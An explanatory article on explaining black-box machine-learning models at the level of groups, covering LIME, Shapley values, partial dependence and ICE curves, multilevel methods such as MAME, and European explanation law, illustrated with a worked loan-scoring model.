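# Explaining black-box models at the level of groups: model-agnostic multilevel explanations

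## Local, global and group explanations of a black-box model

Machine-learning models now help decide who gets a loan and which patient needs a scan, but the most accurate ones are often too large for anyone to follow. A neural network may have millions of weights, and inspecting them reveals almost nothing about why one applicant scored 42 and another 70. Explainable AI tries to explain how such models behave, and most of its methods are either local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, usually by giving each feature a number. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over the whole dataset. A group explanation falls between the two, giving a single explanation for more than one case, but not the whole dataset, where the model behaves in much the same way across the group.

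A black-box model, written *f*, is a trained model that the person explaining it uses only through its inputs and outputs. The internals may be available but too complex to help, or the owner may offer only a query service. An explanation is post-hoc if a separate procedure produces it after training and leaves the model unchanged. It is model-agnostic if that procedure needs no access to the internals and so works on any model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives a contrasting example, saliency maps, which are overlays marking the parts of an image that most influenced the output. These work only on neural networks and other models with gradients.

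Critics object that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still be useful, and cite an experiment in which teams of radiologists and AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with saliency masks than with the black box alone. Both sides accept that the explanation is inexact, so users need to know how inexact it is and on which cases.

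### A loan model to work with

Suppose that a bank's model scores applicants on four features: yearly income and current debt (both in thousands of dollars), years in the present job, and status, meaning employee or self-employed. Inside the box, out of sight of whoever has to explain it, the score for an employee is

$$f = 30 + 0.5 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{years} - \text{debt}$$

For a self-employed applicant, the formula is the same except that debt is added instead of subtracted. (Perhaps the training data included many business owners who borrowed and repaid.) The bank lends to applicants who score 50 or above. On average, applicants have an income of 40, six years in the job and a debt of 10. Half are self-employed, and the four features vary independently of one another. One employee with an income of 40, a debt of 20 and six years in the job scores 30 + 20 + 12 − 20 =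 42, so the bank refuses the loan.

A local explanation accounts for that 42, and a global one accounts for the scores of all applicants. A group explanation covers some of the applicants, as in "For employees, each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by one point." Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give a definition that makes the relation between these types exact. It uses a region *A* of possible inputs and a class of candidate models. A candidate *T* explains *f* on *A* if its error there is within a small tolerance of the lowest error any candidate achieves, and if its complexity (such as the number of rules or non-zero weights) stays under a fixed limit. *T* is a local explanation when *A* is a ball around one case, and a global one when *A* covers every input relevant to the task. The paper names only these two types,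 but *A* can also be the set of all employees, which makes *T* a group explanation.

### LIME: a linear model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. For the refused applicant it works like this:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant, with a little more debt, a little less income, and so on.
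2. Feed each copy to *f* and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real applicant.
4. Fit a linear model with few features to the weighted copies. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

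Here *x* is the case being explained, *z* an altered copy and *z′* a simplified version of that copy; for a text, *z′* lists which words remain. *D* is a distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The term Ω(*g*) limits the explanation's length because it is infinite if *g* uses more than *K* features and zero otherwise. Because an exact solution is intractable, LIME first selects *K* features with the Lasso, a regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then estimates the coefficients by least squares.

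With a table such as the loan data, the fit can use the feature values themselves. If every altered copy remains an employee, LIME recovers the true slopes of +0.5 for income, +2 for years and −1 for debt. But the alterations may also switch some copies to self-employed, where debt raises the score, and a linear model has only one coefficient for debt. If the switched copies have a fifth of the total weight, that coefficient is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. If they have half, it is zero. The width σ, which the user chooses, affects these weights and so changes the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

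Even a rough local explanation can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

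### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Several researchers had already applied it to predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these earlier methods and LIME into one framework called SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

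The average loan score is 62, and that is the best guess about an applicant of whom nothing is known. Reveal the refused applicant's features one at a time. After each step, the guess becomes the average score of all applicants who share the values revealed so far, and the feature just revealed takes the credit or blame for the change. Income and years in the job sit exactly at their averages and move nothing. That leaves debt and status, which can come in either order:

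| Order | Change from debt | Change from status |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then status | 62 → 62, so 0 | 62 → 42, so −20 |
| Status, then debt | 52 → 42, so −10 | 62 → 52, so −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −5 | −15 |

If debt comes first, a debt of 20 changes nothing, because it hurts half of the applicants as much as it helps the others. Once the guess already takes account of employee status, the same debt costs ten points. The two averages add up to −20, the full distance from 62 to 42. For *M* features the general formula is

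$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all features and *f*ₓ(*S*) is the average prediction given the values of the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers plus the average prediction equal the model's prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. Shapley values also seem to match intuition in simple cases. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) told 34 people that a fever and a cough together had raised a patient's disease risk from 20 to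 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values.

Still, the numbers are easy to misread. Debt gets only −5 in the table, yet clearing the debt would raise this applicant's score by 20, enough to get the loan. The Shapley value compares the applicant with the average over everyone, including the self-employed, and it splits the joint effect of debt and status between the two.

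Such a joint effect is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A sum of separate one-feature effects therefore cannot reproduce the model. Lundberg, Erion and Lee extended SHAP to report interactions separately. In the loan case, the interaction between debt and status accounts for −10 of the −20, and their method assigns half of it to each feature. The remaining −10 is the main effect of status, and the main effect of debt is zero.

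Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's weighted regression returns exactly the Shapley values under one particular choice of weights, and their model-agnostic estimator, Kernel SHAP, uses this result. Computing Shapley values exactly is slow because the formula runs over every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. Sampling reduces the computation but can still be slow. For a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, put the processor time for low-variance model-agnostic estimates at almost two days, and for interaction values at more than three years. Their faster exact algorithm works only on models built from decision trees.

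### LIME and SHAP as starting points

Many group methods use LIME or SHAP explanations as input, for instance by clustering them. MAME, proposed by Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020) in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, can build a tree of group explanations on top of LIME. Practitioners also still rely on both methods. Of the 15 experts interviewed in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 had used SHAP-based methods and 7 had used LIME. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, the family that includes LIME and SHAP, though they named 16 different techniques within it.

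A group method built from poor local explanations will pass on their errors, and two recent papers raise some doubt about common local methods. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied Kernel SHAP and LIME to a transparent model whose true feature importances were known. Kernel SHAP's ranking approached the true one as the sample grew, with the rank correlation rising from 0.72 at 25 samples to 0.87 at 500. LIME's rank correlation stayed near 0.63 at every sample size, and its top ten shared only about six features with the true top ten. *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that LIME and local Shapley values can fail to identify the features that matter for a prediction even when the features are independent and the estimates are perfect, so more computing alone would not fix the problem.

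### Partial dependence plots and ICE curves

LIME and SHAP return numbers for one case. The partial dependence plot (PDP), which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, returns a curve for the whole dataset. To draw it for debt, set every applicant's debt to 0, leave their other features alone, and average the scores; then do the same for a debt of 1, of 2, and so on. For a feature with value *v*,

$$\text{PDP}(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v, x_{C,i})$$

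where *N* is now the number of cases and *x*₍C,i₎ stands for the other features of case *i*. In the loan model the result is a flat line at 62. Read on its own, it suggests that debt has no bearing on the score, which is wrong for every applicant.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing the curves before averaging them. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is the same plot for a single case, and the PDP is the average of all the ICE curves. The refused applicant's curve starts at 62 and falls by one point per thousand of debt, while that of a self-employed applicant with the same income and years in the job rises at the same rate. Goldstein and colleagues simulated this situation with 1,000 cases and a feature whose slope was −5 or +5, depending on the sign of another feature. The PDP of the fitted model was nearly flat,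 while the ICE plot showed one group of rising lines and one of falling lines. They found a weaker version of this pattern in Boston housing data, where the age of the homes in a district barely changed the predicted price on average. Colouring the curves by the number of rooms showed that age tended to raise the prediction in districts with larger homes and lower it in the others.

If a feature does not interact with other features, its ICE curves all have the same shape and differ only in height, so the PDP loses only those differences.

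### Heterogeneity and fidelity

Heterogeneity is how much the local explanations differ within a group. For curves, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures it as the variance of the individual effects around their mean at each value of the feature:

$$H(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_i(v) - \mu(v)\bigr)^2$$

Here *h*ᵢ(*v*) is the effect for case *i* and μ(*v*) is the mean effect. If we shift every applicant's debt curve to start at zero, then at a debt of 20, half of the curves are at −20 and half are at +20. Each curve is therefore 20 points from the average, and the variance is 400. Among employees alone, the variance is zero. A large variance is a sign of interaction and means that one curve cannot represent the whole group.

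Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match those of the black box, whether or not the black box is right, so an explanation can match a bad lending model perfectly. For a classifier, fidelity can be the share of cases on which the explanation and the model agree. For numerical predictions, a common measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the explanation reproduces. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) report in *Effector* that one global curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in a neural network's predictions of hourly bicycle rentals.

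An explanation is usually less faithful to the model when it covers a more varied group. For the loan model, the best global explanation that adds up separate effects gives debt no weight and subtracts ten points for being an employee. It therefore predicts a score of 52 for the refused applicant, high enough for the bank to lend. The explanation for employees predicts 42, the actual score.

### Clusters and regions

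A group of cases can be a cluster or a region. To form clusters, an algorithm compares the local explanations, or the cases themselves, and groups those that are similar. Each cluster is a list of members that may have no short description, and assigning a new applicant to a cluster requires an additional rule. A region is defined by conditions on features, such as "employee, with a debt above 15", so anyone can check whether a new applicant belongs to it.

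State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *ReasonX*, use a small decision tree for a cup of water to show the benefit of explaining with conditions. The water is liquid when the room temperature plus the warmth from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. Most tools explain only a fully specified case, such as a room at −10 with a heater adding 20. If the user fixes the room at −10 and leaves the heater open, ReasonX can cover infinitely many cases with one condition, that the water is liquid whenever the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

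In the loan model the two approaches agree, since clustering the applicants by their debt slopes would separate employees from the self-employed exactly. This rarely happens with real models, because a cluster of cases with nearly identical explanations can lack a simple description, and a region that is simple to describe can contain cases that the model handles differently.

### Three meanings of "level"

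Some explanations called "multilevel" or "hierarchical" group features rather than cases. In *Can I trust you more?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) build a hierarchy of features for a single case. The first level gives each feature its own number, and later levels add sets of interacting features. The refused applicant would first get four separate numbers, and then one for debt and status jointly.

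In IBM's later work on generative language models, a level is a unit of text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, adapt LIME and SHAP to models that write summaries or answer questions. Their method, MExGen, can first score whole sentences of the input by their influence on the output, then break only a few of them into phrases or words, which reduces the number of queries to the model. MExGen is easy to confuse with MAME because their papers have similar titles and two of MAME's four authors worked on both, but MExGen explains one input at a time. Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) included MExGen in their toolkit, *ICX360*, and classed its explanations as local.

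Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues group cases, and this is how they distinguish their hierarchy from that of Tsang and colleagues. In a MAME tree, each leaf is one case with its local explanation, the root is a single explanation for the whole dataset, and the levels between them divide the cases into groups that get larger towards the root. For the loan model, a middle level might have two groups, employees with a debt weight of −1 and the self-employed with a debt weight of +1. At the root, these would merge into one explanation with a debt weight near zero.

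## What single-case and whole-dataset explanations miss

The best global explanation of the loan model gives debt a weight of zero, which is wrong for every applicant. Local explanations can give the right weight, but each applicant has a separate one, and none shows which other applicants it fits. Researchers who favour group explanations argue that both problems are common. They also cite European law and a subtler fault in local explanations.

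### Opposite effects cancel in an average

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use a small artificial model to show what an average can hide:

$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

Here *X*₁ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and *X*₂ equals +1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half. When *X*₂ is +1, the prediction rises by 3 for each unit of *X*₁. When *X*₂ is −1, it falls by 3. The global effect of *X*₁ averages over both halves:

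$$\tfrac{1}{2}(3x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-3x_1) = 0$$

The partial dependence plot for *X*₁ is therefore flat, as it was for debt in the loan model, even though *X*₁ strongly affects the predictions. *X*₃ is also +1 or −1 equally often, and *X*₄ varies around *X*₃ with a variance of 1, so the predictions have a total variance of 22. The term 3*X*₁*X*₂ accounts for 9 of that. A global explanation that adds up one effect per feature cannot capture this term, so the best one has a fidelity of 13/22, or 59%. After a split on *X*₂, the same type of explanation reproduces every prediction exactly.

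The effects cancel completely only when the two groups are the same size, which is rare in real data. If *X*₂ is +1 in 80% of cases, the average slope is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8. This is arguably more misleading than zero because it looks like a real finding, yet it is too low for those cases and has the wrong sign for the rest.

Interactions also make explanation methods contradict one another. A PDP measures the effect of *X*₁ with all other features averaged out. Some other methods measure how far the prediction moves when *X*₁ is the last feature to be revealed. The Shapley value averages over all orders and falls halfway between the two:

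| Effect of *X*₁ | All cases | Cases with *X*₂ = +1 | Cases with *X*₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other features averaged out | 0 | 3*x*₁ | −3*x*₁ |
| Shapley value | 1.5*x*₁*x*₂ | 3*x*₁ | −3*x*₁ |
| *X*₁ revealed last | 3*x*₁*x*₂ | 3*x*₁ | −3*x*₁ |

Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods differ only in how they credit interactions, all of their disagreement comes from the interaction terms. No interactions remain within each half of this example, so the methods agree there. The GRANITE procedure searches for such splits.

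Correlated features, such as *X*₃ and *X*₄, cause a separate disagreement between methods. The model's term for *X*₄ is 2*X*₄, so a method that varies only *X*₄ finds a slope of 2. But *X*₃ is usually +1 when *X*₄ is high, and a method that accounts for this also credits *X*₄ with part of the effect of *X*₃. At *x*₄ = 1, the first method gives an effect of 2 and the second about 2.76. If we split the cases on *X*₃, *X*₄ gives no further information about *X*₃ within each group, so both methods find a slope of 2.

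When the effects of *X*₁ cancel out, the zero average is still correct in one sense, because raising *X*₁ by one unit in every case would leave the average prediction unchanged. The mistake is to take the average as a description of individual cases.

Global methods can also avoid the cancellation by averaging the absolute size of each effect. With Shapley values, the average is 1.20 for *X*₁, 2.33 for *X*₄ and 1.00 for *X*₃, so *X*₁ no longer disappears. But the average doesn't show the direction of the effect, and the rank of *X*₁ depends on how the method assigns credit for the interaction. If *X*₁ gets all the credit, its average rises to 2.39 and it ties with *X*₂ as the most important feature. If it gets none, it ties with *X*₂ as the least important.

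A stronger objection is that a global explanation can include interactions. The formula for *f* is a global explanation that is perfectly accurate and fits on one line. Including interactions works well when there are few of them and somebody knows which they are, but 4 features form 6 pairs and 22 features form 231, before counting interactions among three or more. Splitting the cases on *X*₂ turns the product into two statements that are easier to use: *X*₁ raises the prediction in one group and lowers it in the other. The cancellation argument therefore applies to global explanations that add up one-feature effects, which are the most common type. They can be repaired by adding interactions or by grouping cases.

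### Shapley values can credit features that play no part in a prediction

A local explanation seems safe from this problem because it covers a single case. But Shapley values compare the case with the rest of the data, and LIME looks at altered copies, so the model's behaviour elsewhere can still affect the result. *Regional Explanations*, by Amoukou and Brunel, demonstrates this with a model that switches between two formulas. With all its coefficients equal to 1, the model is

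$$f = \begin{cases} X_1 + X_2 & \text{if } X_6 \le 0 \\ X_3 + X_4 & \text{if } X_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose all the features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that each averages zero. For a case with *X*₆ below 0, the prediction is *x*₁ + *x*₂. Changing *X*₃ or *X*₄ makes no difference, so a reader would expect both to get a score of zero.

We find the Shapley values by revealing the features one at a time, as with the refused loan applicant. The effect of revealing *X*₁ or *X*₃ depends only on whether *X*₆ is already known. Before *X*₆ is known, the two formulas are equally likely to apply, so revealing *X*₁ moves the best guess by half of *x*₁, and revealing *X*₃ moves it by half of *x*₃. Once *X*₆ is known, revealing *X*₁ moves the best guess by the full *x*₁, and revealing *X*₃ doesn't change it.

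| Order | Change from *X*₁ | Change from *X*₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Before *X*₆ | 0.5*x*₁ | 0.5*x*₃ |
| After *X*₆ | *x*₁ | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.75*x*₁ | 0.25*x*₃ |

If *x*₁ = 0.2 and *x*₃ = 0.8, then *X*₁ scores 0.15 and *X*₃ scores 0.20, so the explanation ranks *X*₃, which has no influence on this prediction, above *X*₁, which helps to determine it. Leaving *X*₆ aside, an inactive feature outranks an active one in 7 out of 18 randomly drawn cases, or about 39%.

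Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version. Their theorem covers any model that divides the input space into boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit on every feature, and applies a separate linear formula inside each box. The features must be independent. The Shapley value of a feature is then a sum with one part for every box, including all the boxes that do not contain the case. For a feature *l* that none of the boxes puts limits on, such as *X*₁ or *X*₃ above, their formula simplifies to

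$$\phi_l = \bigl(x_l - \mathbb{E}[X_l]\bigr)\sum_{k} a_{l,k}\,\bar{p}_k$$

where *a*ₗ,ₖ is the feature's slope in box *k*. The weight *p̄*ₖ is the probability that the case lies in box *k*, judged only from the features revealed before *l* and averaged over all orders. In the example, the box with *X*₆ above 0 has a probability of one half before *X*₆ is revealed and zero afterwards, so its weight is one quarter. The other box has a weight of three quarters. The weights add up to 1, which means that the Shapley value uses a blend of the feature's slopes from all over the input space. If only a tenth of cases had *X*₆ above 0, the inactive *X*₃ would get 0.05*x*₃ instead of 0.25*x*₃. A feature that does set the limits of a box gets a further term.

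The theorem is narrower than some of the paper's wording suggests. Amoukou and Brunel conclude that a Shapley value can give importance to a feature that is both "locally irrelevant" and "globally irrelevant". By globally irrelevant they mean only that the feature sets no limits on any box. *X*₃ meets that definition, although it determines the prediction in half of all cases. A feature that sets no limits and has no slope in any box still gets a Shapley value of exactly zero. The theorem applies directly to decision trees because they divide the input space into boxes. The paper extends the concern to the many neural networks that are linear in pieces, but the formula is for boxes, and the pieces in these networks usually have slanted borders.

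LIME has a similar problem, for the same reason that it blurred the effect of debt in the loan model. If altered copies with *X*₆ above 0 carry 30% of the total weight, LIME gives *X*₁ a coefficient of 0.7 and *X*₃ one of 0.3. A narrower neighbourhood can fix this for cases far from the border, because then no copy crosses it. The Shapley value has no such setting and does not depend on the distance from the border.

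Defenders of Shapley values can reply that 0.20 is the right answer to a different question, because the values explain the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. Someone who knows only that *x*₃ = 0.8 should raise their guess, since the model might use *X*₃ for this case. When the value of *X*₆ later rules that out, the guess drops, and the drop is attributed to *X*₆. On this view, Amoukou and Brunel have applied a rule that Shapley values were never guaranteed to follow in each part of the input space, rather than found an error. The rule is that a local explanation should give nothing to a feature that neither affects the output nor depends on features that do.

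This reply seems correct, but it doesn't answer the practical objection. A person who wants to know what drives their own result, or what they could change, would take the score for *X*₃ as a reason to raise or lower *X*₃, which would achieve nothing. The refused loan applicant could be similarly misled by a Shapley value of −5 for a debt that lowers their score by 20 points.

The reply also suggests a remedy, which is to compare the case with a more suitable set of cases. If we compare it only with cases where *X*₆ is at or below 0, *X*₁ scores 0.2 and *X*₃ scores zero. *X*₆ also scores zero, since it no longer distinguishes this case from the others, so the resulting group explanation has to state the condition: "Among cases with *X*₆ at or below 0, the prediction is *X*₁ plus *X*₂." R-LOCO, the method the paper proposes, likewise gives each case the feature importances of its group.

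This model can also be explained without groups. Changing each feature very slightly, one at a time, would give slopes of 1, 1, 0 and 0 for *X*₁ to *X*₄, because the model is linear on either side of the border. The same method fails for a model made of decision trees, whose output stays constant over small changes and then jumps, so every slope would be zero. Explaining such a model requires examining its output some distance from the case, and a well-chosen group provides a way to decide how far.

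### Thousands of explanations are too many to read

Even if every local explanation is correct, someone responsible for the whole model still has to read them. At one minute each, 2,500 explanations would take about 42 hours, and few people would remember by the end how the first hundred compared with the last.

Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues illustrate MAME with a dataset of that size, on pump failures in 2,500 wells. One of the middle levels of the tree contains two groups of pumps. All were the same type, but experts recognised that the two groups came from different manufacturers, whose pumps behaved noticeably differently. The global explanation had merged the groups, and a reader of individual explanations would have had to notice the pattern across many wells. This is only one example, and people are good at finding a meaning for a grouping once they see it, but an engineer can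 check a pump's manufacturer and act on it.

The authors also argue from ordinary communication, where people tend to give the general idea before the details. For example, when people call a service provider, a recorded message sorts them by broad type of problem, more specific questions follow, and a human takes over if the problem remains. They add that the organisers of a well-known explainability competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, expected entrants to provide insights about whole classes as well as local explanations.

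To reduce the reading, SP-LIME, a method built on LIME, selects a small, varied set of local explanations to represent the rest. However, it doesn't show where each explanation stops applying. For the model *f* = 3*X*₁*X*₂ + *X*₃ + 2*X*₄, a good sample would include one case with a slope of +3 for *X*₁ and one with a slope of −3, but the reader would have to work out that *X*₂ makes the difference.

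All these ways of shortening the list assume that many of the explanations nearly repeat one another. In both of the worked models above they do so exactly, since each has only two distinct sets of slopes, however many cases there are. Most models are less tidy. Take *f* = *X*₁², with *X*₁ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope at *x*₁ is 2*x*₁, so no two different values of *X*₁ have the same local explanation. Groups can still help here:

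| Groups, each with one straight line | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| One (the whole dataset) | 0% |
| Two (*X*₁ below 0, *X*₁ above 0) | 93.75% |
| Four of equal width | 99.6% |

Two lines capture most of the model's behavior, even though no two cases have the same local explanation. The choice of two groups is a compromise between accuracy and length, not a property of the model, and a different reader might want four. The gain from grouping also depends on the form of the explanation, because a single global curve would show all of *X*₁². Grouping by slope is most useful when the reader wants a few numbers per feature, or when interactions between features rule out a single curve.

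The volume argument applies only to people who need to understand the model across many cases, such as its developers or an auditor. A refused applicant needs only an explanation of their own case. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues cite research finding that data scientists are the first to use explanations in most organisations, and they designed MAME for this audience.

### What European law requires

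European law has mostly dealt with the individual applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues nevertheless present the GDPR as a reason for multilevel explanations, citing legal scholarship that argues local or global explanations alone may not satisfy it in many cases.

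In *Multi layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR*, law professors Malgieri and Kaminski (2020) treat explanation as a circular process with three layers rather than a single fixed statement. The layers are general information about the algorithm, "group-based explanations", and a legal justification of each individual decision. The process starts from the data protection impact assessment, a risk review that a company carries out internally, as prescribed by Article 35 of the GDPR. Malgieri and Kaminski argue that the company can base its explanations to people outside on the findings of this review.

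In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2021) argue that the debate has focused too narrowly on the individual's right to explanation. They call on organisations to use the impact assessment the GDPR already requires to produce layered explanations. They believe this is what the GDPR is trying to do, and that it would also fill gaps between the law's individual rights and its rules for overseeing whole systems. Their argument is partly an interpretation of the law and partly a proposal, and it does not establish a legal duty to produce layered explanations, so Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues overstate the point when they write of meeting the GDPR's requirements.

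The three layers also do not match the levels of a MAME tree, although the middle layer comes closest. The root holds one set of feature weights for the whole dataset, whereas general information about an algorithm could include its purpose and the data it uses. A leaf holds the weights for one case, but weights do not legally justify a decision.

Since then, the Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on individuals' rights under the GDPR in case C-203/22. The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because her credit standing was too low, according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

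In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. For the refused loan applicant, it could be "With a debt of 12 instead of 20, you would have got the loan."

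The Vienna court that referred the case had asked whether the company must also list its profile categories and explain what each one means for the rating. That would have come close to a duty to give group explanations. The Court of Justice of the European Union based its answer on the procedure and principles applied to the individual and did not adopt this requirement. It also ruled that a company claiming information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side. A national law cannot simply exclude such information from the right of access.

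Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right, which applies when an organisation makes a decision about someone based on output from a high-risk AI system. According to Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*, the person can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, but the wording of Article 86 can be read to include those where a human makes the final decision with the system's help.

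In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and delays only certain parts, chiefly Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August. But the delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). For the uses listed in Annex III, among them employment, education and access to essential services, those rules start on 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then.

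Neither the GDPR ruling nor Article 86 requires group explanations, but both allow them. The sentence "For employees, each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by one point" is short and states a principle that the bank's model actually applied to the refused applicant. The global statement that debt carries no weight would misinform the applicant. A group explanation can also misinform if the group contains people whom the model treats differently. Under the Court's test, it would then fail for those people, however well it fits the group on average.

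## Clustering explanations after they have been made

The simplest way to get group explanations is to make a local explanation for every case and then cluster these explanations. Each one is a list of numbers, so any standard clustering algorithm can group them, and the average of the explanations in a group can serve as the group's explanation. These methods differ mainly in which numbers they cluster, and that choice determines which groups they can find.

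### Choosing a few explanations to show

SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed together with LIME, stops short of forming groups. The user decides how many explanations they are willing to read, and SP-LIME picks that many. It puts the LIME weights in a table with one row per case and one column per feature, drops the signs, and gives feature *j* the importance

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i} |w_{ij}|}$$

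where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of feature *j* in the explanation of case *i*. A set of cases scores the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of its explanations. A feature counts in full the first time and adds nothing after that, so near-duplicates are worthless. Finding the best set takes too long for large datasets. SP-LIME therefore adds one case at a time, always the one that raises the score most, which reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest possible score.

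Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the posts SP-LIME selects help people choose between two classifiers. One was the model that relied on words in message headers to recognise posts about atheism, and the other was a version trained after many such words had been removed. The first was more accurate on the standard test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on newly collected web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Crowd workers saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when SP-LIME had picked the posts than when the posts were random.

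However, the score rewards new features rather than new behaviour. In the loan model, every applicant's explanation uses the same features, and the debt weights of −1 and +1 count as equal because the score ignores signs. After the first pick, no other applicant can raise the score, so the selection would include both an employee and a self-employed applicant only by chance. *Learning groupwise explanations for blackbox models* makes the broader objection that methods of this type never directly optimise how well the chosen explanations fit all the other cases.

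### Clustering SHAP values

According to Lundberg and colleagues, clustering applicants or patients on their raw features mixes units such as kilograms and years, and doesn't account for which features matter for the outcome. SHAP values avoid both problems because they are all in the units of the model's output and stay small for features that have little effect. Lundberg and colleagues clustered the SHAP values of 14,407 people in a mortality study, a method they called "supervised clustering", and obtained groups with similar risks for similar reasons. The SHAP software library now has a built-in object for holding such groups.

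Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, tested the idea on artificial data with a known answer. They drew 1,500 cases with ten features and assigned each to one of three classes, with some randomness. Cases mostly fell in the first class if their first two features were both positive, in the second if both were negative, and in the third if the signs differed. The third class therefore contained two sign patterns, positive then negative and the reverse. A two-dimensional plot of the raw data showed no groups, but the SHAP values of a model trained on the data formed four clusters, one for each of the first two classes and one for each sign pattern in the third.

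Lin and Fukuyama adapt the waterfall plot to display a cluster. For one case, this plot starts at the average prediction and adds the SHAP values one at a time, largest first, until it reaches the case's own prediction. The refused loan applicant's plot would start at 62, drop 15 points for status and 5 for debt, and end at 42. For a cluster, the plot uses the average SHAP values of its members. With three classes, each SHAP value is a set of three numbers, so the bars become a path through three dimensions, which they flatten onto a page. The paths for the two routes into the third class took different directions but ended close together.

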